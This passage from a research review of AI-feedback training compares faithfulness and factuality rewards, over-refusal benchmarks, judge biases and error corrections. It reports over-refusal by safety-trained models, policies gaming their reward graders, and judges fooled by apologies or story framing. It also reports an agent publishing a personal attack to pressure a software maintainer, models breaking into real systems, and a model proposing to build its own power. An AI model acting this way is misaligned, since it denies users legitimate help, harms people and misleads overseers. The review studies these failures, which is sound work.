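| Training of Qwen3-4B | Unfaithful summaries | Unfaithful answers from documents | Creative writing | Hard general prompts |
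|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 3.3% | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing reward only | 24.3% | 2.7% | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.7% | 0.9% | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 1.0% | 27.5 | 12.4 |

*From Yu and colleagues. Higher is better in the last two columns.*

Training on faithfulness alone nearly halved the creative writing score, while training on writing alone more than tripled the rate of unfaithful summaries. HARPO avoided both kinds of damage. But with the training prompts in random order, its rate of unfaithful summaries was 4.1%, no better than averaging the two rewards. The order of the prompts therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the bonus rule, though Yu and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

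The faithfulness figures are also the least independent of any in these studies, because the reward model also graded the test summaries. Yu and colleagues warn readers about this overlap. The reward model detected only 61% of the summaries that people had labelled as containing unsupported text. Until someone grades the summaries independently, the fall from 7.3% to 1.1% mainly shows that the policy learned to score well with its reward model.

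Describing images is a similar task, because the picture is the source. In RLAIF-V, an AI labeller checks each claim in a description against the picture, such as whether there is a dog on the sofa. The labeller needs no search engine, but it must interpret the picture correctly. If it tends to hallucinate the same objects as the policy, it will approve the errors that training should remove.

### Factuality labels without a source

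Some developers ask a strong model whether an answer is true without giving it a source to check against. Chaduvula and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini this way to correct their preference labels. It judged each answer as a whole, from memory, with instructions to count anything vague or unverifiable as false.

They also changed DPO's loss for pairs with one factual and one false answer. The new loss subtracts 100 from the gap that DPO measures between the two answers, so the policy has to separate them much further before the loss becomes small. This extra margin accounted for most of the reduction in Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate, which was 30.2% after ordinary DPO, 28.0% with only the labels corrected, 15.0% with only the margin and 8.4% with both.

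To get more false answers, the researchers had a model insert two or three errors into correct ones. The right label for these answers was known from the start, so this part of the feedback didn't depend on GPT-4o-mini's knowledge.

The method does much better on prompts like those in its training data than on AlpacaEval's everyday requests.

| Model | Similar prompts, before | Similar prompts, after | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after |
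|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

*Hallucination rates, from Chaduvula and colleagues.*

The average rate across the seven models fell from 22% to 12% on similar prompts, but only from 3.5% to 3.1% on AlpacaEval. Qwen3-8B's rate fell by four fifths on the similar prompts but showed no improvement on AlpacaEval, where it rose by about ten answers out of 805, which could be chance. Most models already did well on AlpacaEval, so there was less to fix. GPT-4o-mini also graded both tests.

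A multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA gives better evidence because it has an answer key. Qwen2.5-14B, the only model tested this way, improved its score from 50.0% to 58.5%, whereas ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. A gain of that size on 500 questions is unlikely to be chance. The model's helpfulness on AlpacaEval, again as scored by GPT-4o-mini, stayed the same.

### The checker and the source

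When feedback checks facts, the labeller judges truth instead of general quality, and it usually has sources to consult. The Washington experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes, because the judge without sources was rating overall quality rather than truth. To measure what the sources add, the experiment would have needed another policy, trained on yes-or-no verdicts about facts that the same checker gave without the web passages.

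The studies in which the feedback model had no sources suggest that asking about facts helps a good deal by itself. Llama 1's confidence was nearly as useful as Wikipedia for biographies, and GPT-4o-mini's labels improved results on TruthfulQA. But the biographies were of well-known people, who appear often even in a small model's training data. For an obscure person, low confidence can show that a claim is doubtful, but if the model is confident in two claims and one is false, only a source can show which.

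*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tried the reverse, with a source but no AI to judge whether claims are true. A very small model picks out the subject and object of each sentence, and a program counts how often their words appear close together in Wikipedia. Of 700 sentences that the team checked by hand, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20. The model being trained loses a little reward for sentences with low counts and gains a little for those with high counts. It also gets a reward when its final answer matches the reference answer.

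| Average accuracy over five question sets and four models | |
|---|---|
| Original models | 33.0% |
| FSPO, the best rival that uses an AI checker | 35.5% |
| Wikipedia counts | 38.5% |

*Averages calculated from the results of Fan and colleagues.*

On the two Qwen3 models, training with counts took less than two hours on average, compared with ten for FSPO. If simple counts can beat an AI checker, much of the value of fact-checking feedback may come from the source. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because FSPO also rewards correct final answers, and in tests by Xie and colleagues it did worse than rewarding final answers alone. Training with counts could therefore beat FSPO even if most of the gain came from the reference answers. Three other methods in the comparison were designed for different purposes, such as teaching a model to admit ignorance, which gets no credit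 on a test of accuracy.

Counts also don't capture what a sentence says about the two things it mentions. People often expect Haruki Murakami to win the Nobel Prize, so his name probably appears near the words "Nobel Prize" fairly often, and the false claim that he won in 2023 could earn a reward. An AI checker given the same articles could find that the prize went to Jon Fosse.

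## How much of the gain comes from saying less?

A model that refused every request would never give a harmful answer, and one that made no claims would never hallucinate. Training against either fault can therefore push a model towards saying less, so a lower error rate doesn't show whether its answers improved or it gave fewer of them. The best recent methods for reducing harm cause little or no extra refusal. In factuality training, much of the measured improvement can come from the model declining questions and giving shorter answers, though declining is often right.

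### Harmless questions that look dangerous

Models rarely refuse ordinary questions, so researchers measure over-refusal with questions that only sound dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used set that contains 250 of these, written by hand. Some contain a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others ask about violence in video games or historical events. The researchers also made small changes to produce 200 questions that a model should refuse. For example, they changed killing a Python process (stopping a program) to killing a person. A model that answers everything does perfectly on the first set, so the second is needed to show that it also answers questions it should refuse.

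Llama 2, a Meta chatbot trained with human feedback, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions. It partly refused another 22%, for example by warning that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then suggesting ways to do it. When Röttger and colleagues removed Meta's default instructions, full refusals fell to 14%. The training was the same in both tests, so a refusal rate also depends on the instructions a model receives.

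By 2024, newer models could answer nearly all of XSTest. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a language model to write harmful requests and turn each into several harmless ones. Three other models voted on whether the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused. Cui and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. The share may be higher among the hard ones, because models are more likely to refuse a harmful prompt.

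They also tested 32 models on 600 toxic prompts. The models that refused the most toxic prompts also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order). Reporting only one of the two rates can mislead. Later versions of GPT-3.5, for instance, refused fewer harmless prompts but were also less safe. The correlation is across finished models, so it doesn't prove that training a particular model to be safer must make it refuse more harmless prompts.

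### Refusals before and after training

Mu and colleagues measured both rates for the policies they trained at OpenAI.

| Policy | Harmless prompts refused | XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 1.9% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| Human safety labels | 15.3% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Rules and AI grader | 3.0% | 0.5% | 4.8% |

*People judged the first column, GPT-4 the second and Llama Guard 2 the third.*

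Training with rules and an AI grader raised needless refusals by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. On 588 other harmless prompts, OpenAI's own grader measured a rise from 2.2% to 5.1%, so the training probably did increase needless refusals slightly.

XSTest made the policy trained on human labels look much less cautious than it was. The first column covers 283 prompts, about 198 from XSTest and about 85 from real conversations with chatbots. If people and GPT-4 judged the XSTest answers alike, that policy refused roughly 40% of the prompts from real conversations, while the policy trained with rules refused about 9%.

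Choosing between these two policies depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a needless refusal. The human labels prevented 3.6 more unsafe answers per 100 harmful requests than the rules did, but caused 12.3 more refusals per 100 harmless ones. If half of all dangerous-looking requests are truly harmful, the human labels are better when one harmful answer is worse than about 3.4 needless refusals. If only one in ten is truly harmful, a harmful answer has to be worse than about 31 needless refusals. OpenAI's combined score assumes a particular tradeoff by giving the two rates equal weight.

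The Qwen team's experiment gives the clearest example of safety through refusal, with a classifier supplying the reward.

| Reward | Safe answers | Refusals | Win rate on ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-4B) | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Safety only | 100% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Safety and helpfulness | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

*From the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, without step-by-step reasoning. WildGuard judged safety and refusals.*

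The policy trained with both rewards became much safer and refused less often than the original model, so extra refusals can't explain the gain. The safety-only result is harder to interpret because the Qwen team doesn't specify which of the test's 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts the refusal rate covers. If it covers all of them, the safety-only policy must have refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts. If it covers only the harmful ones, the refusals were excessive only where a safe and useful answer was possible, and over-refusal remains unmeasured.

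The problem barely showed up in general ability tests. The safety-only policy lost one point on ArenaHard, a set of difficult everyday requests, and none on competition mathematics. Steady scores on such tests, which developers often report after safety training, are poor evidence that a model hasn't become too quick to refuse.

### Helping with the safe part of a request

Many requests allow something between full compliance and refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants technical details for igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3, trained to either comply or refuse, answered in full when the question sounded like an engineering problem but refused when the same question was worded more suspiciously. GPT-5, trained with safe-completions, withheld the numbers but pointed to safety standards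 and offered to draft questions for a supplier.

The newer method scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and multiplies the two scores. An answer that suggests safe alternatives counts as helpful even if it doesn't do what the user asked. The scores below are invented to show how this works.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
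| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General advice with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

A seriously dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. But as the last row shows, if the safety score falls only gradually for minor violations, the policy can get more reward by breaking the rules slightly than by following them.

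Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. One had refusal training, and the other was trained with a newer method. The newer version gave fewer unsafe answers to requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It was about as safe as the refusal-trained version on plainly malicious requests, and its safe answers were more helpful. The helpfulness comparison somewhat favours the newer method because it leaves out unsafe answers, so full but unsafe answers to borderline requests didn't raise the refusal-trained version's score.

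In *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), one model drafts an answer and a second gives written feedback, earning a reward when the feedback improves the answer. Training the two models together reduced both unsafe answers and over-refusals. Detailed feedback worked better than a standard sentence based on the correct label, especially when the first model had wrongly refused.

### Wrong answers replaced by no answer

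Training against hallucination raises the same problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small open models on questions that call for short answers and questions that call for long ones. On the short-answer questions, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.1. A model could therefore expect a higher score from declining than from answering whenever its chance of being right was below 10%.

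| Qwen3-4B | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, before training | 33.7% | 65.9% | 0.4% |
| TriviaQA, after training | 41.2% | 18.8% | 40.0% |
| SimpleQA, before training | 2.7% | 70.6% | 26.7% |
| SimpleQA, after training | 0.7% | 5.0% | 94.3% |

*From Wang and colleagues. The last column is the remainder, mostly declined questions.*

On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the model got more answers right, but about five sixths of the fall in wrong answers came from giving no answer. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, the entire fall came from giving no answer. For every 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the model gave 656 fewer wrong answers. Most users would probably accept the change, although the number of right answers also fell, from 27 to seven.

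Wang and colleagues observed that a model learns to decline much faster than it learns to answer correctly. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to admit when it didn't know, and when tested without that instruction, the model stopped declining unanswerable questions altogether. A low hallucination rate measured with such an instruction may therefore not carry over to everyday use.

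### Fewer claims, higher accuracy

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and 14 are true, so its accuracy is 70%. After training, the model's answer makes only eight claims, of which seven are true. Accuracy rises to 87.5%, but the reader gets half as many true claims. The shorter answer may still be better, because it contains one false claim instead of six. If each true claim adds one point and each false claim subtracts *c* points, the long answer scores 14 − 6*c* and the short one scores 7 − *c*, so the short answer is better whenever *c* is above 1.4.

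Wang and colleagues' long-answer results mostly follow this pattern. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were true gives the number of true claims per answer.

| Qwen3-4B | True claims, before | True claims, after | False claims, before | False claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| General factual questions | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
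| Biographies | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |

*Calculated from the results of Wang and colleagues for the version in which the checker also saw a summary of the model's reasoning.*

The first two rows show a loss of information. The number of true claims in the biographies rose, but it fell to 2.7 in another version of the training, where the checker saw only the final answer. The loss isn't inevitable. In the Meta experiments described earlier, rewarding the share of true claims also raised their number.

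The reward in this study favoured short answers. As with the all-or-nothing reward described earlier, an answer lost the full point for a single unsupported claim, but it lost at most 0.2 for giving little information. A refusal contains no unsupported claims, so it would presumably score about 0.8. Attempting an answer would then score higher on average only if the chance of getting everything right were above 80%.

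Refusals also improved the test results. The share of biographies with no false claims rose from 5% to 44%, but an answer that made no claims counted as correct. Human readers found that the trained model declined to answer about 30% of the questions, so refusals may account for most of the 39-point improvement.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep answers informative. One rewarded the policy when a judge found its answer better and more informative than the original model's. This hardly increased the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many false ones that the judge preferred the short, accurate answers. The other rewarded the number of claims directly, which produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

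### Why most tests reward guessing

Rewarding only right answers encourages models to guess rather than decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while declining earns none. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for declining. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below an answer containing false claims.

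They propose adding a confidence threshold *t* to each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. Answering with 80% confidence earns 0.2 points on average, and answering with 60% confidence loses 0.6.

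OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article about the research, shows how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, answering 24% of the questions correctly compared with 22%. But o4-mini answered 75% incorrectly and almost never declined, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% incorrectly and declined 52%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) updates the argument and includes an experiment on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and gave a final answer only if it judged the two attempts consistent.

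| Model | Right, before | Right, with check | Wrong, before | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

*Wrong answers calculated from the published scores.*

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank all four lower for using it. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the points for a right one, all four score higher with the check. When the models were told the scoring rule but didn't use the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

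The same incentive can arise in AI feedback. If a labeller scores "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer, training on its labels rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues nevertheless list RLAIF among the methods that have reduced hallucinations such as common misconceptions. They cite Constitutional AI for this, but its main results are about harm.

### When is "I don't know" the right answer?

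A model should decline to answer when a question has no answer, or when its chance of being correct is too low for the stakes. A wrong guess about an acronym usually does little harm, but a wrong guess about how much weight a lift can carry could be dangerous. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so the developer has to choose how confident it must be before it answers.

But declining is the wrong remedy when the model knows the relevant facts and fails to use them. Hu and colleagues describe a user who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there. The researchers also asked models to choose between two similar scientists using a description that ruled one of them out. In one version of the test, between 2.5% and 37% of answers were wrong, depending on the model and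 its settings. In many of these cases, the model correctly answered separate questions about the same facts. Training it to decline would prevent the wrong answer, but would also stop it from giving a correct answer it could have worked out.

A fair report on factuality training should therefore include the error rate, the number of correct claims per answer, and how often the model declines questions it could have answered. Measuring the last of these requires a test with answerable questions. In one part of *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), declining was correct for all 100 questions, so a model that never answered would have scored 100%. In a separate 50-question test that included answerable questions, GPT-4o produced no hallucinations when told to decline if it lacked evidence, but it also declined 10% of the questions it should have answered.

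Researchers can find out which questions a model is able to answer by asking it each one several times before training. Wang and colleagues did this to choose questions for their long-answer training, keeping those that a model got right in some but not all of eight attempts. The questions it got right every time would make a good test of whether training had taught it to decline too often.

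## What can the measurements not show?

Counting refusals and lost facts makes a study fairer, but in most of these experiments the judge that counted them was a language model or a classifier, which also makes errors. If the labeller makes the same errors as the judge, training can teach the policy to write exactly the answers that the judge scores incorrectly.

### When labeller and judge have similar tastes

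In OpenAI's rule-based experiment, unsafe answers fell by 87% when measured by the grader that supplied the reward, but by 66% when measured by Llama Guard 2. Some of that gap may be because the two graders use different definitions of harm.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured favouritism more directly. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The large models then judged these "students" against each other. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's 60% of the time, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student 40% of the time. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is a fifth higher than that. The leakage score is each judge's excess for its own student, averaged over the two judges.

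| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Answers written by the judge | 23.6% |
| Answers from a model fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Answers from another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| Answers from a different series by the same company | 2.8% |
| Preference labels from the judge, used for DPO | 5.2% |

*From Li, Sun and colleagues, for Mistral-7B students and judges from the GPT and Gemini families.*

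The last row is the closest to RLAIF. For two evenly matched students, a score of 5.2% means that each judge gives its own student a win rate of about 53%. A student evidently picks up much less of a model's preferences by training on its choices than by training on its text. But this experiment used a single round of DPO on fixed pairs, and a policy trained for longer against the same labeller has more opportunity to learn that labeller's preferences. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, two rounds were enough to make the model judge its own answers too favourably.

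The score can also miss preferences that two judges share. It was close to zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama 3.3, which may mean that neither favoured its own student, or that both favour the same kind of answer. In the second case, replacing a GPT-4o judge with Llama would produce agreement that seems reassuring but adds no new information.

Style seems to account for much of the effect. The judges recognized their own students' answers only slightly better than chance, yet a small classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on subjective questions, as questions about harm often are.

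Human labels give a more direct check. Li, Sun and colleagues collected comparisons in which one of the two answers came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4 wrongly chose that answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly chose the other. A prompt meant to reduce the bias didn't help, but adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points. GPT-4 also ranked itself one place higher on the AlpacaEval leaderboard than people ranked it on LMArena, a site where users vote on answers, although one place for one model is very weak evidence of self-preference.

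Related judges aren't always lenient. The larger Qwen model, for example, judged the Qwen team's policy more harshly than the outside classifier did. A developer who uses a related judge therefore can't assume whether it will be too lenient or too harsh.

### Apologies, stories and instructions

Some real AI judges favour apologies, like the labeller in the earlier invented example. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 models as judges of safety. They took answers such as a list of tweets promoting a conspiracy theory and added an opening sentence that apologised and said a chatbot could not respond, but they left the tweets in. A judge comparing the two versions should call a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic one as safer. Eight of the other ten judges also favoured the apologetic version, with its wins exceeding its losses by 39 to 83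 points.

The effect is much smaller when the two answers really differ. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's answers and compared them with another model's, the win rate changed by 1 to 15 points. A training method that only taught a policy to apologise first could still gain 15 points with the most susceptible judge. Longer wording with the same content made hardly any difference, so when judges favour long answers, the extra content may be the reason. The judges that agreed best with people were not consistently the hardest to sway.

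Specialised safety classifiers have a similar weakness. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model retell 100 answers as stories. People had labelled half of the original answers harmful, and a human annotator gave each retold answer its original label, so the true share of harmful answers stayed at 50%.

| Classifier | Flagged, original | Flagged, as stories | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, as stories |
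|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 55% | 39% | 6 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| ShieldGemma | 30% | 17% | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| WildGuard | 55% | 47% | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% | 58% | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

*Calculated from the error rates that Eiras and colleagues report.*

The harm measured by the HarmBench classifier fell by 16 points when answers were turned into stories, but changed very little when they were turned into bullet points. Training doesn't normally make a chatbot tell stories, but it does change style. Anthropic's early models picked up comforting phrases, and Tencent's model became more elaborate. Answers from before and after training may therefore differ in how easily a judge can read them, as well as in how harmful they are.

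The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the measured share of harmful answers. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge saved answers from six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench, and changed only the wording of its instructions. All 12 versions contained the same definition of harm. The measured share of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. The gap between the two models could therefore be about 10 points or about 32, so judging both with the same instructions doesn't make the size of the difference reliable.

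Most of this variation came from requests for copyrighted text, where the harmful share moved by 40 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in the other six categories. Zhang had no human labels to show which wording was best. Giving the judge a more precise definition may not solve the problem either. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed a verdict when given a definition of safety that conflicted with the one they already had. A developer who revises its rules may therefore get judgments based partly on the judge's earlier definition.

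Adding more judges has limited benefits. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that a carefully chosen panel was more accurate and harder to sway than a single model, but still sensitive to style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026), cited earlier on judges performing near chance, compared four judges' verdicts on answers to jailbreaks with 6,642 human labels. On some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

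Those accuracy figures probably understate how accurate judges are in ordinary use. People labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. For the same reason, the study can show how often a flag is wrong, but not how often judges miss harm altogether.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, a little algebra can remove their effect on the average. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. When the true share of harmful answers is t, the judge will flag

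observed rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

This is the general form of the sum used earlier for toxicity. Collecting the terms that contain t gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + t × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for t gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges.

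Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and training lowers the share of flagged answers from 20% to 8%.

before: (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.85 = 17.6%

after: (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85 = 3.5%

Harm has fallen by 80%, not by the 60% that the raw figures suggest.

This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates before and after training. If training changes the style of the harmful answers so that the judge catches only half of them, the second figure becomes 0.03 / 0.45, or 6.7%, even though the observed rate is still 8%.

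| Sensitivity after training | Specificity after training | True rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 3.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 6.7% |
| 0.22 | 0.95 | 17.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 5.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.2% |

In the third row, harm hasn't fallen, and the whole measured improvement comes from a change of style. A sensitivity of 0.22 is extreme, though ShieldGemma's was only 0.30 on the stories. The last two rows show that small changes in specificity also matter. When few answers are harmful, most flags are false alarms, so a small change in the false alarm rate changes the estimate a lot.

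The judge's verdicts can't show which row is true. Error rates measured on a public test set, or on the supervised baseline's answers, may not apply to the trained policy, so people have to read a sample of that policy's answers.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the shortcut can fail badly. Mistral Large judged how two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions. Fiedler then compared several estimates with the true result from an answer key.

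| Estimate | Gemma's lead in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Checked sample, extended by the judge | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models with one set of error rates nearly tripled an already wrong result and gave a range that excluded the true value. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is less than one for an imperfect judge, so it enlarges every difference between two observed rates, including a false one. Yue and Vance found the same problem in news comments, where this correction more than doubled the false rise in toxicity, to 2.02 points per level of reply.

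Training also makes the policy a different model, so reusing the judge's error rates from before training is the same shortcut that failed in biology.

The last row of the table uses a method called PPI++, which starts from human labels on a random sample of the model's own answers:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose that people find 7% of the sampled answers harmful, while the judge flags 9% of the sample and 8% of all the answers. The sample seems to have contained slightly more harm than usual, so the method adjusts the human figure by the judge's difference, multiplied by a weight λ. With λ at 0.8, the estimate is 7 + 0.8 × (8 − 9) = 6.2%. The method chooses λ to reduce random variation. If the judge is useless, λ goes to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, the method got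 the direction right but overstated the lead, so it doesn't fully correct for a very poor judge. It did well on mathematics questions, where the true difference was 0.3 points.

The human-checked sample also has to be large enough. In the example above, suppose people check 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers to measure the judge's error rates. The formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues then gives the 3.5% estimate a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, even if the judge had scored an unlimited number of answers. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's specificity, so checking 1,000 harmless answers instead of 100 reduces the margin to about 1.6 points.

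### Harm too rare to appear in a test

Even a perfect judge can't find what the test doesn't contain. Suppose that a policy gives no harmful answers to 300 harmful requests. If its true rate is p, and each answer is independent, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^300

A chatbot that answers harmfully 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers in 300 trials. A test that finds none in 300 trials is therefore still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of about 1%. When a test finds no harmful answers, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. At a rate of 1%, a chatbot that received 100,000 harmful requests a day would give 1,000 harmful answers a day.

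When harm is rare, false alarms also outnumber the real cases. If 100 of a million answers are harmful, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.999, far better than any in the tests above, would flag 90 harmful answers and about 1,000 harmless ones.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how much effort it can take to find rare events. The company was looking for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give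 a meaningful rate, because most of the transcripts had nothing to do with security tests and the scan looked for only one kind of event.

### Fixed prompts and determined users

A harm rate averaged over a fixed set of prompts measures the risk from someone who asks each question once and accepts the answer. Two policies can both score 1% on a test of 1,000 requests and still carry different risks. If the first has a 1% chance of failing on every request, someone who repeats one request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer. If the second always fails on the same ten requests and never on the others, repeating a request doesn't help, but any of the ten that becomes public will work every time for everyone.

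People who want to misuse a model also reword their requests based on its replies, which a test with a fixed list of prompts can't reproduce. In the 2026 jailbreak study described earlier, some jailbreaks still worked on models that refused every plain harmful request. Dung and Mai quote the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs".

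The measurements also reveal little about long conversations, because most of the tests in the earlier sections contain one request and one answer. A real user can spread a harmful project over many messages that each look innocent. A model trained on single exchanges may also behave differently later in a conversation, as the small Llama model trained with Constitutional AI seemed to.

An agent may do harm through an action rather than through text. A summer 2026 Anthropic report on failures of AI agents describes a case in which a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack to force the maintainer to change their mind. A toxicity classifier might have caught that text but could not have caught the break-ins, because the commands would have been harmless in the simulation that the models had been told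 they were in. Whether the commands did harm depended on a network connection. A labeller who sees only the transcript is in the same position as one asked to judge a factual claim without a source.

### Traits that the labels do not name

A harmlessness label records a judgment about the faults named in the labeling instructions, but training can also change a model in ways that nobody measured. In a small example from Anthropic's 2023 study, a model proposed building up its own power.

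Reading the training data may not reveal such traits. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass an automated safety screen and still make a model misaligned. In a separate experiment described by Anthropic, a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too, but only when both models had started from the same base model. Training a model on its own rewrites, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI, can meet that condition. The owl experiment doesn't show whether rewrites or preference labels pass on traits in this way, and the studies of AI feedback reviewed here did not test for it.

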